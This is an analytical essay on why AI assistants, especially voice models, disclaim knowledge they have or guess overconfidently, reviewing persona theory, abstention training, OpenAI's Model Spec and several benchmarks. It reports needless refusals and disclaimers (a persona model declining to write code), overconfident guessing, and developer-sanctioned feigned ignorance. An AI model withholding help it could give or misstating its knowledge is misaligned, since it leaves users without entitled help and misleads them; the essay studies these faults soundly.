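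Some designers build human speech habits into their voice models. In 2025, the company Sesame released a demonstration with two voices, Maya and Miles. TechSpot reported that Sesame's speech model adds breath sounds, chuckles and occasional self-corrections to make the conversation feel natural. A PCWorld reviewer ended his conversation with Maya because its hesitations, and the way its voice dropped when it seemed to confide in him, sounded too much like an ex-girlfriend's.

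Developers can get a similar effect from a cascaded system by prompting for it. LiveKit, which sells tools for building voice agents, has a guide called *Prompting voice agents to sound more realistic*. It advises replacing "I can definitely handle that for you" with a version that includes "yeah", "um" and "so", with pauses of 300 milliseconds between them, and ends in "no problem". The agent's certainty is the same in both versions. The guide also warns that developers have to repeat the instruction in several places, because the text model is trained to produce clean, grammatical prose and doesn't sound hesitant by default.

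These hesitations resemble performed humility because they imitate a sign of doubt whether or not the system has any. But they are not claims of ignorance. An agent that says "Yeah, um, so, I can do that" is still saying it can do the task. "I'm no expert on baking" disclaims knowledge even in a brisk and fluent voice. A silence may mean only that the system is waiting for a search result. Maya's pauses are therefore no evidence that voice assistants disclaim knowledge they have, and a tester should score the words and the sound separately. Designers could also tie the sound to the system's confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025), which is about getting models to express uncertainty faithfully, includes a prompt that asks for a natural, conversational style but allows filler words only where they match the model's actual confidence.

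### Why modesty and not boasting?

Imitation alone predicts very little about whether a model will sound modest, because it would explain overconfidence just as easily. The internet has at least as many confident experts, salesmen and forum posters as humble ministers, and a model that learned from all of them could sound like any of them.

Defenders of the second view can answer that a model doesn't average the people it has read. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on a reply in effect makes the model more like the sort of character who would give it. If that character is polite and self-effacing, the model adopts the modest manner too, even in situations where no one trained for it.

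Marks and colleagues point out that assistants already say things about themselves that are true only of humans. When asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which its developers probably didn't intend. A voice model could pick up "I'm no expert" in the same way. They also warn against training a model to say "I don't know" about instructions it has been told to keep private, because the false reply suggests a character who is willing to lie. They prefer "I can't say". They are unsure how completely the theory explains what assistants do.

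Several findings about models' internals fit the theory. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions corresponding to character traits formed within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped where the default assistant sits among a model's other characters, and Marks and colleagues report that the characters closest to it are helpful, professional human types.

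*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested which characters' habits a model adopts by training it on 8,000 short stories about human helpers. In the stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. In ordinary chat afterwards, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed the preference, so the model had learned both habits, and the character it was playing determined which one it showed.

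In a further experiment, the assistant copied helpers with mementos of elite universities more than twice as often as otherwise identical helpers from less famous ones (49.6% against 21.7%). The implications for hedging are unclear, because a well-educated professional may carefully qualify every statement or may be used to being believed and so hedge less.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is much more relevant to "I don't know" than the examples of bees and crows. The researchers started with an idea from cognitive therapy, that people's beliefs about themselves shape their reactions to all sorts of events. They wrote a few hundred brief reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, from the standpoint of someone who believes they are incapable, and a matching set from the standpoint of someone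 who feels capable. Neither set contained factual questions. After training on one set or the other, the models took a factual quiz with "I don't know" among the options.

The "incapable" models chose "I don't know" more often than the "capable" ones in all five sets of models tested, by 7 to 16 percentage points. When the researchers removed that option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both answered correctly, the incapable version had chosen "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable one.

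This is the best evidence that a self-image can produce performed humility, because the models disclaimed knowledge that they showed when they had to answer. But a ratio for correct answers doesn't show whether the models also abstained more on questions they would have got wrong, so this isn't evidence of the full pattern. Some of the difference may also come from the comparison models, which were trained to feel capable and may have abstained less than usual. The characters were also extreme. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, none of them trains its assistant to think itself incapable, although *Open Character Training* (2025) includes a "remorseful" character whose written description has it constantly apologise and suggest that others could easily do better.

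A model playing a character can disclaim knowledge even when the character's description doesn't tell it to. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave two models programming tasks and a life story to adopt. One story, about a research librarian called Linnea, did not mention programming or how to respond to requests for it. Claude Opus 4.8 opened 55 of 60 replies with some version of "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and 12 of the 60 contained no code. Its average test score fell from 0.92 without a character to 0.67. GPT-5.5, given the same story, wrote the code and never disclaimed anything. Salomon and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because they noticed the disclaimers only after reading the replies, but a difference of 55 to none is unlikely to be chance.

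The same biography had very different effects on the two models, so knowing a model's character isn't enough to predict how it will speak. This suggests a way to distinguish the second view from the first in voice assistants. A company may give its voice product a chattier, more self-effacing character than its text product. If that character causes the disclaimers, giving it to the text model should produce them there too, with no loss of knowledge.

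A model that can play a modest character may still be bad at playing an ignorant one. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) had models speak as characters who could not hear a remark or did not understand the language it was in. In most of their replies, the 11 open-weight models used information the character didn't have, although most of the models could correctly identify what the character had perceived. This makes it less likely that a humble persona would reliably withhold an answer. It fits the bread exchange, where a correct answer followed the disclaimer.

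## The view that developers' training and instructions produce the hedging

Developers can unintentionally cause an assistant to make needless disclaimers about its own knowledge. They train models to admit ignorance, write rules about which subjects call for a warning, and tell voice models what to do while they wait for information. On the third view, choices like these explain why an assistant would disclaim knowledge of baking, whether or not the model picked up a modest character from human writing. If so, the developer could remove the disclaimers by changing the training or the prompt.

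### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Instruction tuning can teach a model to guess, because a model trained only on questions with answers learns to give an answer whether or not it knows one. To counter this, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, first had a model answer every question in a training set. They then trained it on the same questions with the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, the expression of uncertainty replaced the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses this method because it is widely adopted, with "I don't know" as the reply to questions the model can't answer.

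R-Tuning mostly worked. Zhang and colleagues used a score that rises when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On exam questions from subjects it had trained on, the text model LLaMA-13B scored 68.87 after R-Tuning and 51.93 after ordinary tuning. On other subjects, it scored 77.41 and 67.38, respectively. Smaller models usually gained less, and LLaMA-7B did better with ordinary tuning on one set of unfamiliar questions (78.08 against 74.61).

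The models' habit of expressing doubt also carried over to a test they had not trained on. Developers want this if the models have learned to connect doubt with ignorance, but the phrase will also spread to new subjects if it is all they have learned.

Several features of the method could teach the model to say "I am unsure" without teaching it when to say so. In the main version, the phrase follows the correct answer, which the researchers took from the answer key, so the model practises giving a right answer and then doubting it. If it learns the fact during this training, it may keep expressing doubt about an answer it now knows.

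Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no answer key. They asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions whose answers varied most as unsure. This generally improved the scores too, but it marks half the questions as unsure regardless of how many the model can answer. If a model could answer 80 of 100 questions, it would be trained to express doubt on 50, including at least 30 it could answer. It would then express too much doubt, though it might still do so more often for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

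Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model*, applied the approach to Qwen2-Audio, an open model that takes in speech, music and other sounds. They asked it each training question five times and kept the original answer only if the model was right every time. Otherwise, they replaced that answer with "I don't know". A model that gets a question right nine times in ten has a 41% chance of at least one mistake in five tries, so it would often learn to disclaim questions it usually answers correctly.

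They tested the trained model on multiple-choice questions about recordings and compared it with telling the untrained model it could say "I don't know". The table shows how many right answers each method lost and how many wrong answers it prevented. Both figures are in percentage points of all questions, calculated from their published scores.

| Recordings | Right answers lost, prompt only | Wrong answers avoided, prompt only | Right answers lost, training | Wrong answers avoided, training |
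|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 2.70 | 15.32 | gained 0.75 | 10.81 |
| Music | 0.90 | 11.68 | 3.74 | 15.57 |
| Speech | 6.91 | 7.51 | 2.85 | 11.11 |

The prompt worked well for sounds and music but badly for speech. The model said "I don't know" to about 14% of the speech questions, which removed nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. Refusing 14% of the questions at random would have had about the same effect. Training worked much better on speech, which is evidence against the idea that abstention training usually teaches a model to say "I don't know" regardless of what it knows. These are net changes, since some answers also switched between right and wrong. The results come from one seven-billion-parameter model.

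Ma and colleagues proposed the Reliability Gain Index, which would detect an empty phrase. They divide the share of previously wrong answers that the model no longer gives (the increase in humbleness) by the share of previously right answers that it no longer gives (the increase in conservativeness), then take the logarithm. An index of zero means the method removes right and wrong answers at the same rate, as performed humility would. For the prompt on speech, the net shares are about 15% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones, so the index would be close to zero.

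Training labels can also go out of date. Ma and colleagues build a separate training set for each model because models differ in which questions they can answer. A developer who reused an old set on a stronger model would train it to disclaim knowledge it has. Similarly, a voice model trained to say "I don't know" about opening hours might keep saying it after the developer connected it to a model that can search the web. There is no public evidence that any company has made this mistake.

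A model can also learn to say "I don't know" based on a question's subject. If it got most of the medical questions in its training set wrong, saying "I don't know" to every medical question would fit the training examples fairly well. Research on text models suggests that instruction tuning can make them decline questions they could answer.

### What the companies ask for in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic treat needless self-doubt as a fault. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

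One of OpenAI's examples is about MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a program computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears on many web pages, so a model can memorise it. OpenAI finds minor fault with a correct reply that begins "If I remember correctly". For the hash of "gremlin", which the model has not memorised, OpenAI wants it to say that it isn't sure and recommend using a program to compute it.

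OpenAI also tells the model to avoid excessive hedging, disclaimers and reminders that it is an AI, partly because users may find them condescending. It asks the model to be humble without "downplaying its own capabilities and potential". Anthropic similarly asks Claude, in its constitution, to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. By these standards, "I'm no expert on baking" is a mistake if a correct explanation follows.

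A ranking alone doesn't determine how often a model should hedge, because that also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. If a developer turned OpenAI's ranking into training scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, a model that maximised its expected score would gain nothing by hedging. It would answer confidently when its chance of being right was above 50% and decline to answer when it was below.

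If the developer worries more about confident errors and lowers their score from 0 to −16, hedging becomes the best choice whenever the chance of being right is between 50% and about 94%. The ranking is unchanged, but a model that is right nine times in ten about baking would now hedge all its baking answers, unless it could tell which ones were more reliable. OpenAI has not published the scores it uses in training, so this is only an illustration.

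OpenAI generally discourages disclaimers but mainly makes exceptions for advice on subjects such as law, medicine and money. There, it wants the assistant to say briefly that it is not a professional, recommend seeing one where appropriate, or both. The rule applies to these subjects regardless of how likely the model is to be right.

In one example, a user gets dizzy after standing up too quickly. OpenAI's preferred reply explains that this is typically caused by a sudden drop in blood pressure, known as orthostatic hypotension, and adds when to see a doctor. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" names the same cause but breaks the rule. The rule is reasonable, since the model has not examined the user. OpenAI also expects the model to offer some help with its disclaimer. When a user asks whether to buy a stock, OpenAI rejects a reply that says the model has no licence and offers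 little else.

The rule on professional advice also takes precedence over the warning against hedging. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. The warning against hedging is a guideline, the lowest level, while the rule on professional advice is at the developer level, so a company building a product can switch the disclaimers off but a caller can't. Read literally, these levels mean that a caller who tells the assistant to stop saying it isn't a doctor should still hear some such reminder.

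All this explains "I'm not a doctor" much better than "I'm no expert on baking". Baking is not a sensitive subject, so the model would have to overgeneralise from the medical and legal examples to disclaim expertise in it. It could, because people who ask about dough also want advice, but nobody has shown that this happens.

OpenAI allows feigned ignorance in a few cases. In one example, a developer tells a bot called Fred to hide that it is based on GPT-4. If a user asks about this, OpenAI accepts the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred". OpenAI also wants a model to feign ignorance when a user tries to get it to confirm a chemical weapon recipe. It expects such cases to be very rare in normal use, but in them a developer asks the model to deny knowledge it has. Marks and colleagues' warning about false "I don't know" replies applies here too.

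In its rules for spoken replies, OpenAI asks for brief, conversational answers that sound like a person speaking. The rules set no separate standard for expressing doubt, but some of the preferred answers contain mild hedges. When a user asks how similar humans and chimpanzees are, the preferred answer begins "Very similar, I'd say" and gives the share of DNA they have in common. The rejected answer, which OpenAI calls non-conversational, simply states that they are quite similar. The rejected answer also ends with an unhelpful question, so the hedge is not the only difference. Another preferred answer, about an arcade game, ends with "Maybe it's just more of a good thing?" A model trained on many such examples could learn to sound tentative in speech. But these hedges are weak, and the assistant does not disclaim knowledge of a subject it knows in any of the spoken examples.

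Developers can train a model's statements about itself directly. If a user asks whether the model is conscious, OpenAI rejects both yes and no as answers and prefers that the model say it is quite uncertain. The company calls this a practical choice and believes it also reflects the scientific consensus. The comparison with baking is limited because there is no known answer about consciousness against which to check whether the model expresses too much doubt.

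These aims date from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Spec that December and again on 18 August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Models also don't always do what the Spec asks. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short text conversations and had another model grade the replies. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some improvement was to be expected because the Spec had changed after OpenAI trained the older models. If Willison was right that ChatGPT's voice mode still used a model from the GPT-4o era in April 2026, its users were talking to a model from a generation that followed the Spec less closely. However, the test did not include speech, and it averaged fewer than three prompts for each of the 225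 points it covered. It can't show how often any model hedges needlessly, and in some of the failures the model may have expressed too little doubt.

### Instructions for a voice model

A company that builds a product on GPT-Live writes a prompt telling the voice model how to behave. The template in OpenAI's prompting guide describes a calm, friendly assistant that speaks warmly and is "clear and direct, not overly cheerful". That description doesn't include modesty, and the instruction to be direct should discourage it. The rules on delegation are more likely to cause disclaimers.

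Under the template, the voice model should call the background model when a request needs careful reasoning or one of the background model's tools. It should not do so when it can answer from the conversation or from a result that is still current, or when it first has to ask what the user means. Neither rule covers the question about cold dough, which needs no tool and little reasoning but can't be answered from the conversation. OpenAI presumably expects the voice model to answer such questions itself, since the guide mentions replies that the voice model can handle alone. A cautious voice model might still delegate the question, and would then have to follow the instruction not to guess while waiting.

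Suppose a caller asks a travel company's assistant whether Lisbon is in the same time zone as London. It is, and the voice model can very probably say so without help. If it delegates the question anyway, it has to hold the answer back and fill a few seconds until the result arrives. OpenAI advises developers to let GPT-Live choose its own wording for ordinary replies, so it could say "One moment, I'm checking," which signals that an answer is coming, or "I'm not sure, let me look that up," which sounds like ignorance.

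The ban on guessing is sensible for prices and bookings, which the voice model can't know. OpenAI tells developers to have the model wait for the result before stating a price or confirming a booking. But it also warns that a spoken "I'm checking that" doesn't mean any background work has started. If the voice model says this but never sends the question, the caller gets no answer.

Some of OpenAI's sample characters are designed to hold back. A fractions tutor keeps its listening sounds neutral about whether the learner's answer is correct, and a brainstorming partner speaks with "little thinking pauses". Neither prompt includes an instruction to claim ignorance, and a good human tutor would also let a pupil finish. The sample prompts for casual and formal speech both require the model to keep every qualification, which should at least stop it from dropping a justified hedge when it speaks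 casually.

Prompts are easier to test than training because a developer can change one line without changing the model. A tester could ask GPT-Live the same easy questions with and without the prompt's ban on guessing. If removing the ban stops the disclaimers and the answers stay just as accurate, the ban was causing the disclaimers. This test is possible only in the developer version, because OpenAI writes the prompt for ChatGPT.

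In ChatGPT, a warning may come from OpenAI's safety checks rather than the voice model. These checks run during the conversation, and if they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply or play a spoken safety message. A user asking about drug doses might not be able to tell that message from the voice model's own words, so a tester would need to record which part of the system produced each warning.

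### What OpenAI tested

Developers also influence a model through what they measure before releasing it. OpenAI used matched conversations of five to ten minutes to test how pleasant GPT-Live was to talk to and how well the conversation flowed. It had similar priorities in an earlier upgrade, the June 2025 update to Advanced Voice, which it advertised as having subtler intonation and a more realistic cadence, including pauses.

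Some of the safety tests in the GPT-Live system card used recordings that users had agreed to share, and others used artificial speech written to cover difficult cases. OpenAI chose cases that the older voice models handled badly, in categories such as sexual content and emotional reliance. Testers also tried to provoke unsafe replies with the extra safeguards switched off. The card reports no test of calibration. OpenAI may have run one without publishing it, but nothing public shows whether GPT-Live expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

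The published tests would probably not detect performed humility. People chatting for ten minutes have no answer key, so they can mistake a needless disclaimer for good manners or a confident error for knowledge. In a safety test, an extra disclaimer rarely makes a reply worse. If OpenAI chose between versions of the model on these results alone, it would have little reason to reject the more modest one. Many ordinary accuracy tests, by contrast, discourage disclaimers because they reward guessing.

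### Training against caveats

OpenAI also trains its models to use fewer caveats, which complicates the third view. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, one of ChatGPT's text models, to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends, citing user feedback. The same update reduced "overly declarative phrasing", so the company was also trying to correct overconfidence.

This is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't want needless disclaimers outside a few areas such as professional advice. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that such disclaimers are a side effect of training. OpenAI had unnecessary caveats to remove, so its earlier training had either produced them or failed to prevent them. A tester could ask the versions before and after such an update the same questions. If the newer version disclaims less but is no more accurate, that would show that training can change the disclaimers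 without changing what the model knows.

The March update was also for text. ChatGPT's voice mode still used its older model a month later, so people may have kept hearing caveats they no longer saw on screen. GPT-Live has since replaced that model as the default. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Live to respond safely using the same infrastructure as its flagship models, but has not said whether it also trained GPT-Live to drop needless caveats.

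Removing only the unnecessary caveats is hard because the developer has to know which questions the model can answer. Abstention training is difficult for the same reason. Penalising all caveats would be easier, but it would also remove the justified ones, and the model would sound just as sure when it was wrong.

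## The view that overconfidence, not false modesty, is the usual fault

On the fourth view, assistants claim to know too much far more often than too little, but needless disclaimers are easier to notice. Anyone can hear "I'm no expert on baking", but only a listener who already knows the answer, or checks it later, will notice a confident error. Anecdotes would therefore make false modesty seem common even if it were rare. Most of the systematic evidence comes from text models, though one recent study tested a speech model.

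### Models that overrate their own chances

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success on a task before trying it. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most tended to give higher estimates to tasks they went on to solve than to tasks they failed. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

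In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, with a dollar gained for each success and a dollar lost for each failure. They chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Although the models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out, every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and made money, although its stated estimates fell only a little. GPT-4.1 kept accepting and roughly broke even. Sonnet 3.5 thus acted cautiously while still overstating its chances, which is nearly the reverse of an assistant that disclaims knowledge and then answers correctly.

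In a third experiment, ten models gave a new estimate after each step of a longer software task. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

The researchers asked for these numbers, which concern programming and come from models now at least a year old. A model that gives itself an 85% chance when asked for a figure might still begin an ordinary reply with "I'm no expert".

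### Questions that have no answer

An overconfident model would also be expected to answer questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. In one, a dog owner asks how much medicine to give and states the prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises, concern things nobody knows, or depend on personal opinion.

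Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that how often they abstained varied enormously by dataset. Some abstained almost every time on a collection of well-known unknowns, while some almost never abstained on medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than small ones. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Their written reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite final answer.

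The datasets also contained answerable questions, so they can help test for false modesty. When models abstained, they were usually right to. If needless abstention were common, many of those abstentions would have been on answerable questions. This is good evidence for the fourth view, but its strength depends on the share of unanswerable questions. If half the questions in a test are unanswerable, a model that abstains at random will be right to abstain half the time.

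Newer models still answer too readily. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open text models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they compared the model's scores for the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. The higher score matched whether the model then answered or abstained about 98% of the time. On average, the answer token scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

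Nguyen and colleagues traced this overconfidence to a small set of components in each model. Those in earlier layers made the model more likely to answer, and those in later layers counteracted them, often too weakly. The models also abstained on some questions they should have answered, so one model can have both faults.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute overconfidence to the way developers score models. Some errors begin in pretraining, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most tests don't reward that answer.

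If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model with probability *p* of being right averages *p* points by answering and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore never lowers its average score, however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give partial credit, though its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

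They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain.

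OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |

The last two columns are calculated for 100 questions. The older model, o4-mini, scores higher if errors carry no penalty and much lower if each error deducts 3 points. Gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 51 more questions per hundred and gave only two fewer right answers. If the two models know roughly the same facts, almost all of those extra abstentions replaced errors. A developer can evidently make a model admit ignorance much more often without making it disclaim much that it knows.

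Scoring of this kind discourages abstention, but it does much less to discourage disclaimers. A grader that checks only the answer would normally accept "I'm no expert, but the cold slows the yeast". A model trained to do well on such tests could learn never to decline a question and still begin its answers with a disclaimer. The fourth view needs another argument to explain why disclaimers should also be rare.

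DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that the people who rate replies for preference training tend to favour those that are fluent, complete and confident, so the model learns to sound sure whether or not it has any basis for what it says. For example, a model asked when a parcel will arrive replies that it should take three to five business days, although it has no access to shipping records. DeVilling compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Politeness in DeVilling's sense means giving people the answer they want, whereas in Brown and Levinson's theory a polite speaker would soften the answer.

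DeVilling also points out that a model with accurate internal probabilities may not word its answers honestly. It could be 70% confident in each of 50 answers, get 35 of them right, and still state all 50 as fact. Performed humility would be the opposite mismatch, in which a model is almost certain and nearly always right but sounds doubtful.

The essay supports its argument with examples but does not test whether preference training has this effect. Kirichenko and colleagues tested copies of Tülu 3, a Llama-based model, saved after successive stages of training. On most kinds of unanswerable question, abstention tended to improve through instruction tuning and preference training, but it fell after the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems a program could check, such as maths problems. In this model, then, the decline came from rewarding correct answers, as Kalai and colleagues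 would predict, and not from human preferences. Other developers may use different raters and instructions, so DeVilling could still be right about their models.

### A speech model that rarely declines

Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about speech in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*. They gave the open speech model Qwen2-Audio a recording of a passage read aloud and a typed question about it. Some questions had no answer in the recording. They also tested a cascaded system that combined Whisper with the text model Qwen2.5.

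Each system ran under two prompts. One only asked for an answer. The other told the system to use only the recording and to say so if the information was not in it.

The main set had 376 questions about recordings by 40 human readers. Of these, 141 had an answer in the recording and 235 did not. The unanswerable questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose writers designed them to look answerable. An earlier set of 100 questions used synthetic speech, and a language model wrote its 40 unanswerable questions.

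| System and recordings | Answered the unanswerable: plain prompt | Answered the unanswerable: told it could decline | Declined the answerable: plain prompt | Declined the answerable: told it could decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, human | 94.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Cascade, human | 87.2% | 67.7% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio, synthetic | 92.5% | 17.5% | 6.7% | 61.7% |
| Cascade, synthetic | 62.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 6.7% |

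Qwen2-Audio was very overconfident on the human recordings. When allowed to decline, it stopped inventing answers to about 57 of the 235 unanswerable questions and wrongly declined only one of the 141 answerable ones. Its accuracy on the answerable questions fell only slightly, from 80.1% to 79.4%.

The synthetic set is weaker evidence of false modesty than its refusal rate suggests. With the plain prompt, the model answered only 18 of the 60 answerable questions correctly. With the same permission to decline, it answered 9 correctly and declined 37 (61.7%). Losing half its right answers is a serious loss, but the model had previously answered most of the declined questions incorrectly. Declining a question it would have got wrong isn't performed humility, although the researchers count it as over-refusal because the recording contained the answer.

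The length of the recordings also makes that figure harder to interpret. Qwen2-Audio processes only the first 30 seconds of a recording, and the synthetic ones ran from 31 to 55 seconds. If an answer came after the cut-off, the model's disclaimer was accurate. Nesterenko and colleagues found 24 of the answers word for word in the transcripts, and only one came after the cut-off, so missing answers may explain little of the result. But they could not check the 30 questions that required an inference. They cut all the human recordings to 30 seconds and kept only questions whose answers fell within that time.

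To find out whether the synthetic voice mattered, they asked the same 214 questions about synthetic and human readings of the same passages. With permission to decline, Qwen2-Audio answered 78.6% of the unanswerable questions about the synthetic readings and 72.2% of those about the human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The cascade's rate rose from 11.1% with the synthetic readings to 65.9% with the human ones. Whisper made more mistakes with human speech, such as turning "Monterey" into "Ontario". A tester who used only synthetic speech would have concluded that the cascade was good at admitting ignorance.

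Asking the model the same unanswerable question ten times rarely revealed any doubt. On 92% of these questions, it either answered every time or declined every time, and it usually answered. The researchers could partly predict which questions it would answer from its internal state before it replied. Their predictor scored 0.773, where 0.5 is chance, but this was the best of sixteen versions, and the model had declined very few questions for comparison.

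This tests whether a model notices that a recording lacks some information. It does not test expertise, and a model could invent a detail about a history passage and still say it is no expert on baking. Qwen2-Audio is also a small model from 2024, so its rates can't be applied to GPT-Live or Gemini Live.

### From 4% to 59%

Current commercial models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics whose main score penalises wrong answers. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, out of the questions it fails to answer correctly.

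Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These results are for typed questions, but a voice assistant that delegates to one of these models could pass its guesses on to the caller.

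A rate of 59% means that a model guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions it doesn't get right, not on 59% of all questions. If it gets 60 questions out of 100 right, it guesses wrongly on about 24 of the other 40 and abstains on about 16.

The rate is also a poor guide to false modesty, because needless abstention improves it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If it then starts saying "I don't know" to 20 of the questions it had been getting right, its rate falls to 10 out of 60, or about 17%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in a September listing by Artificial Analysis. It had presumably learned to decline nearly every question it couldn't answer, and perhaps many that it could. We can't tell from the rate alone whether Gemini 4 Argon's 4% reflects excellent judgement or excessive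 caution.

Accuracy helps to separate the two. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The firm added that some other models had improved their rates but lost accuracy. Those models may have begun to withhold answers they knew, or they may have known less.

### Hard questions and easy ones

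Defenders of the other views can accept nearly all of this and still think performed humility is common, because a model can be overconfident on hard questions and too modest on easy ones. Psychologists have found this pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect.

Suppose a model says it is 80% sure of every answer. It gets 49 of 50 easy questions right and 20 of 50 hard ones. Overall it is right 69% of the time, so a study that reports only the average will show overconfidence of 11 percentage points. But on the easy questions, which would include one about cold dough, it is right 98% of the time, so its stated confidence is 18 points too low.

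Most of the tests behind the fourth view use hard or unanswerable questions. These are well suited to finding overconfidence, but a model can't be too modest about a question that has no answer. Studies that include easy questions are more informative, and the results on Qwen2-Audio favour the fourth view. Of the 141 questions whose answers were in the recordings, the model got about 80% right and declined at most one. Barkan and colleagues also cite work by Xu and colleagues, who found that difficulty affects calibration less in models than in people. If so, the hard–easy effect may be weaker in models.

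But an assistant's confidence could vary with the subject of a question as well as its difficulty. It could guess freely about history and still disclaim every medical answer, including the easy ones. A general test of facts would show it to be overconfident and would usually score its right answers the same with or without a disclaimer.

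## Does the model hold the answer it says it lacks?

A tester can check whether a model has an answer it disclaims by letting it decline a question and then requiring it to answer. Researchers have done this with text models and found that the models decline some questions they can answer and rather more that they can't. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a voice assistant.

### "Unknown" and "Cerulean"

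In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 logic problems to three commercial text models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each problem listed some facts and a conclusion that was definitely true or false given those facts, and the model had to say which. Half the problems came from FLD, a set of computer-generated deductions of up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which is written in ordinary language.

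The researchers then asked again with "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, from about 79% to just under 60%, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. These abstentions were mostly not random. When the researchers repeated the problems a model had abstained on, it abstained in all three repeats on 66% of them.

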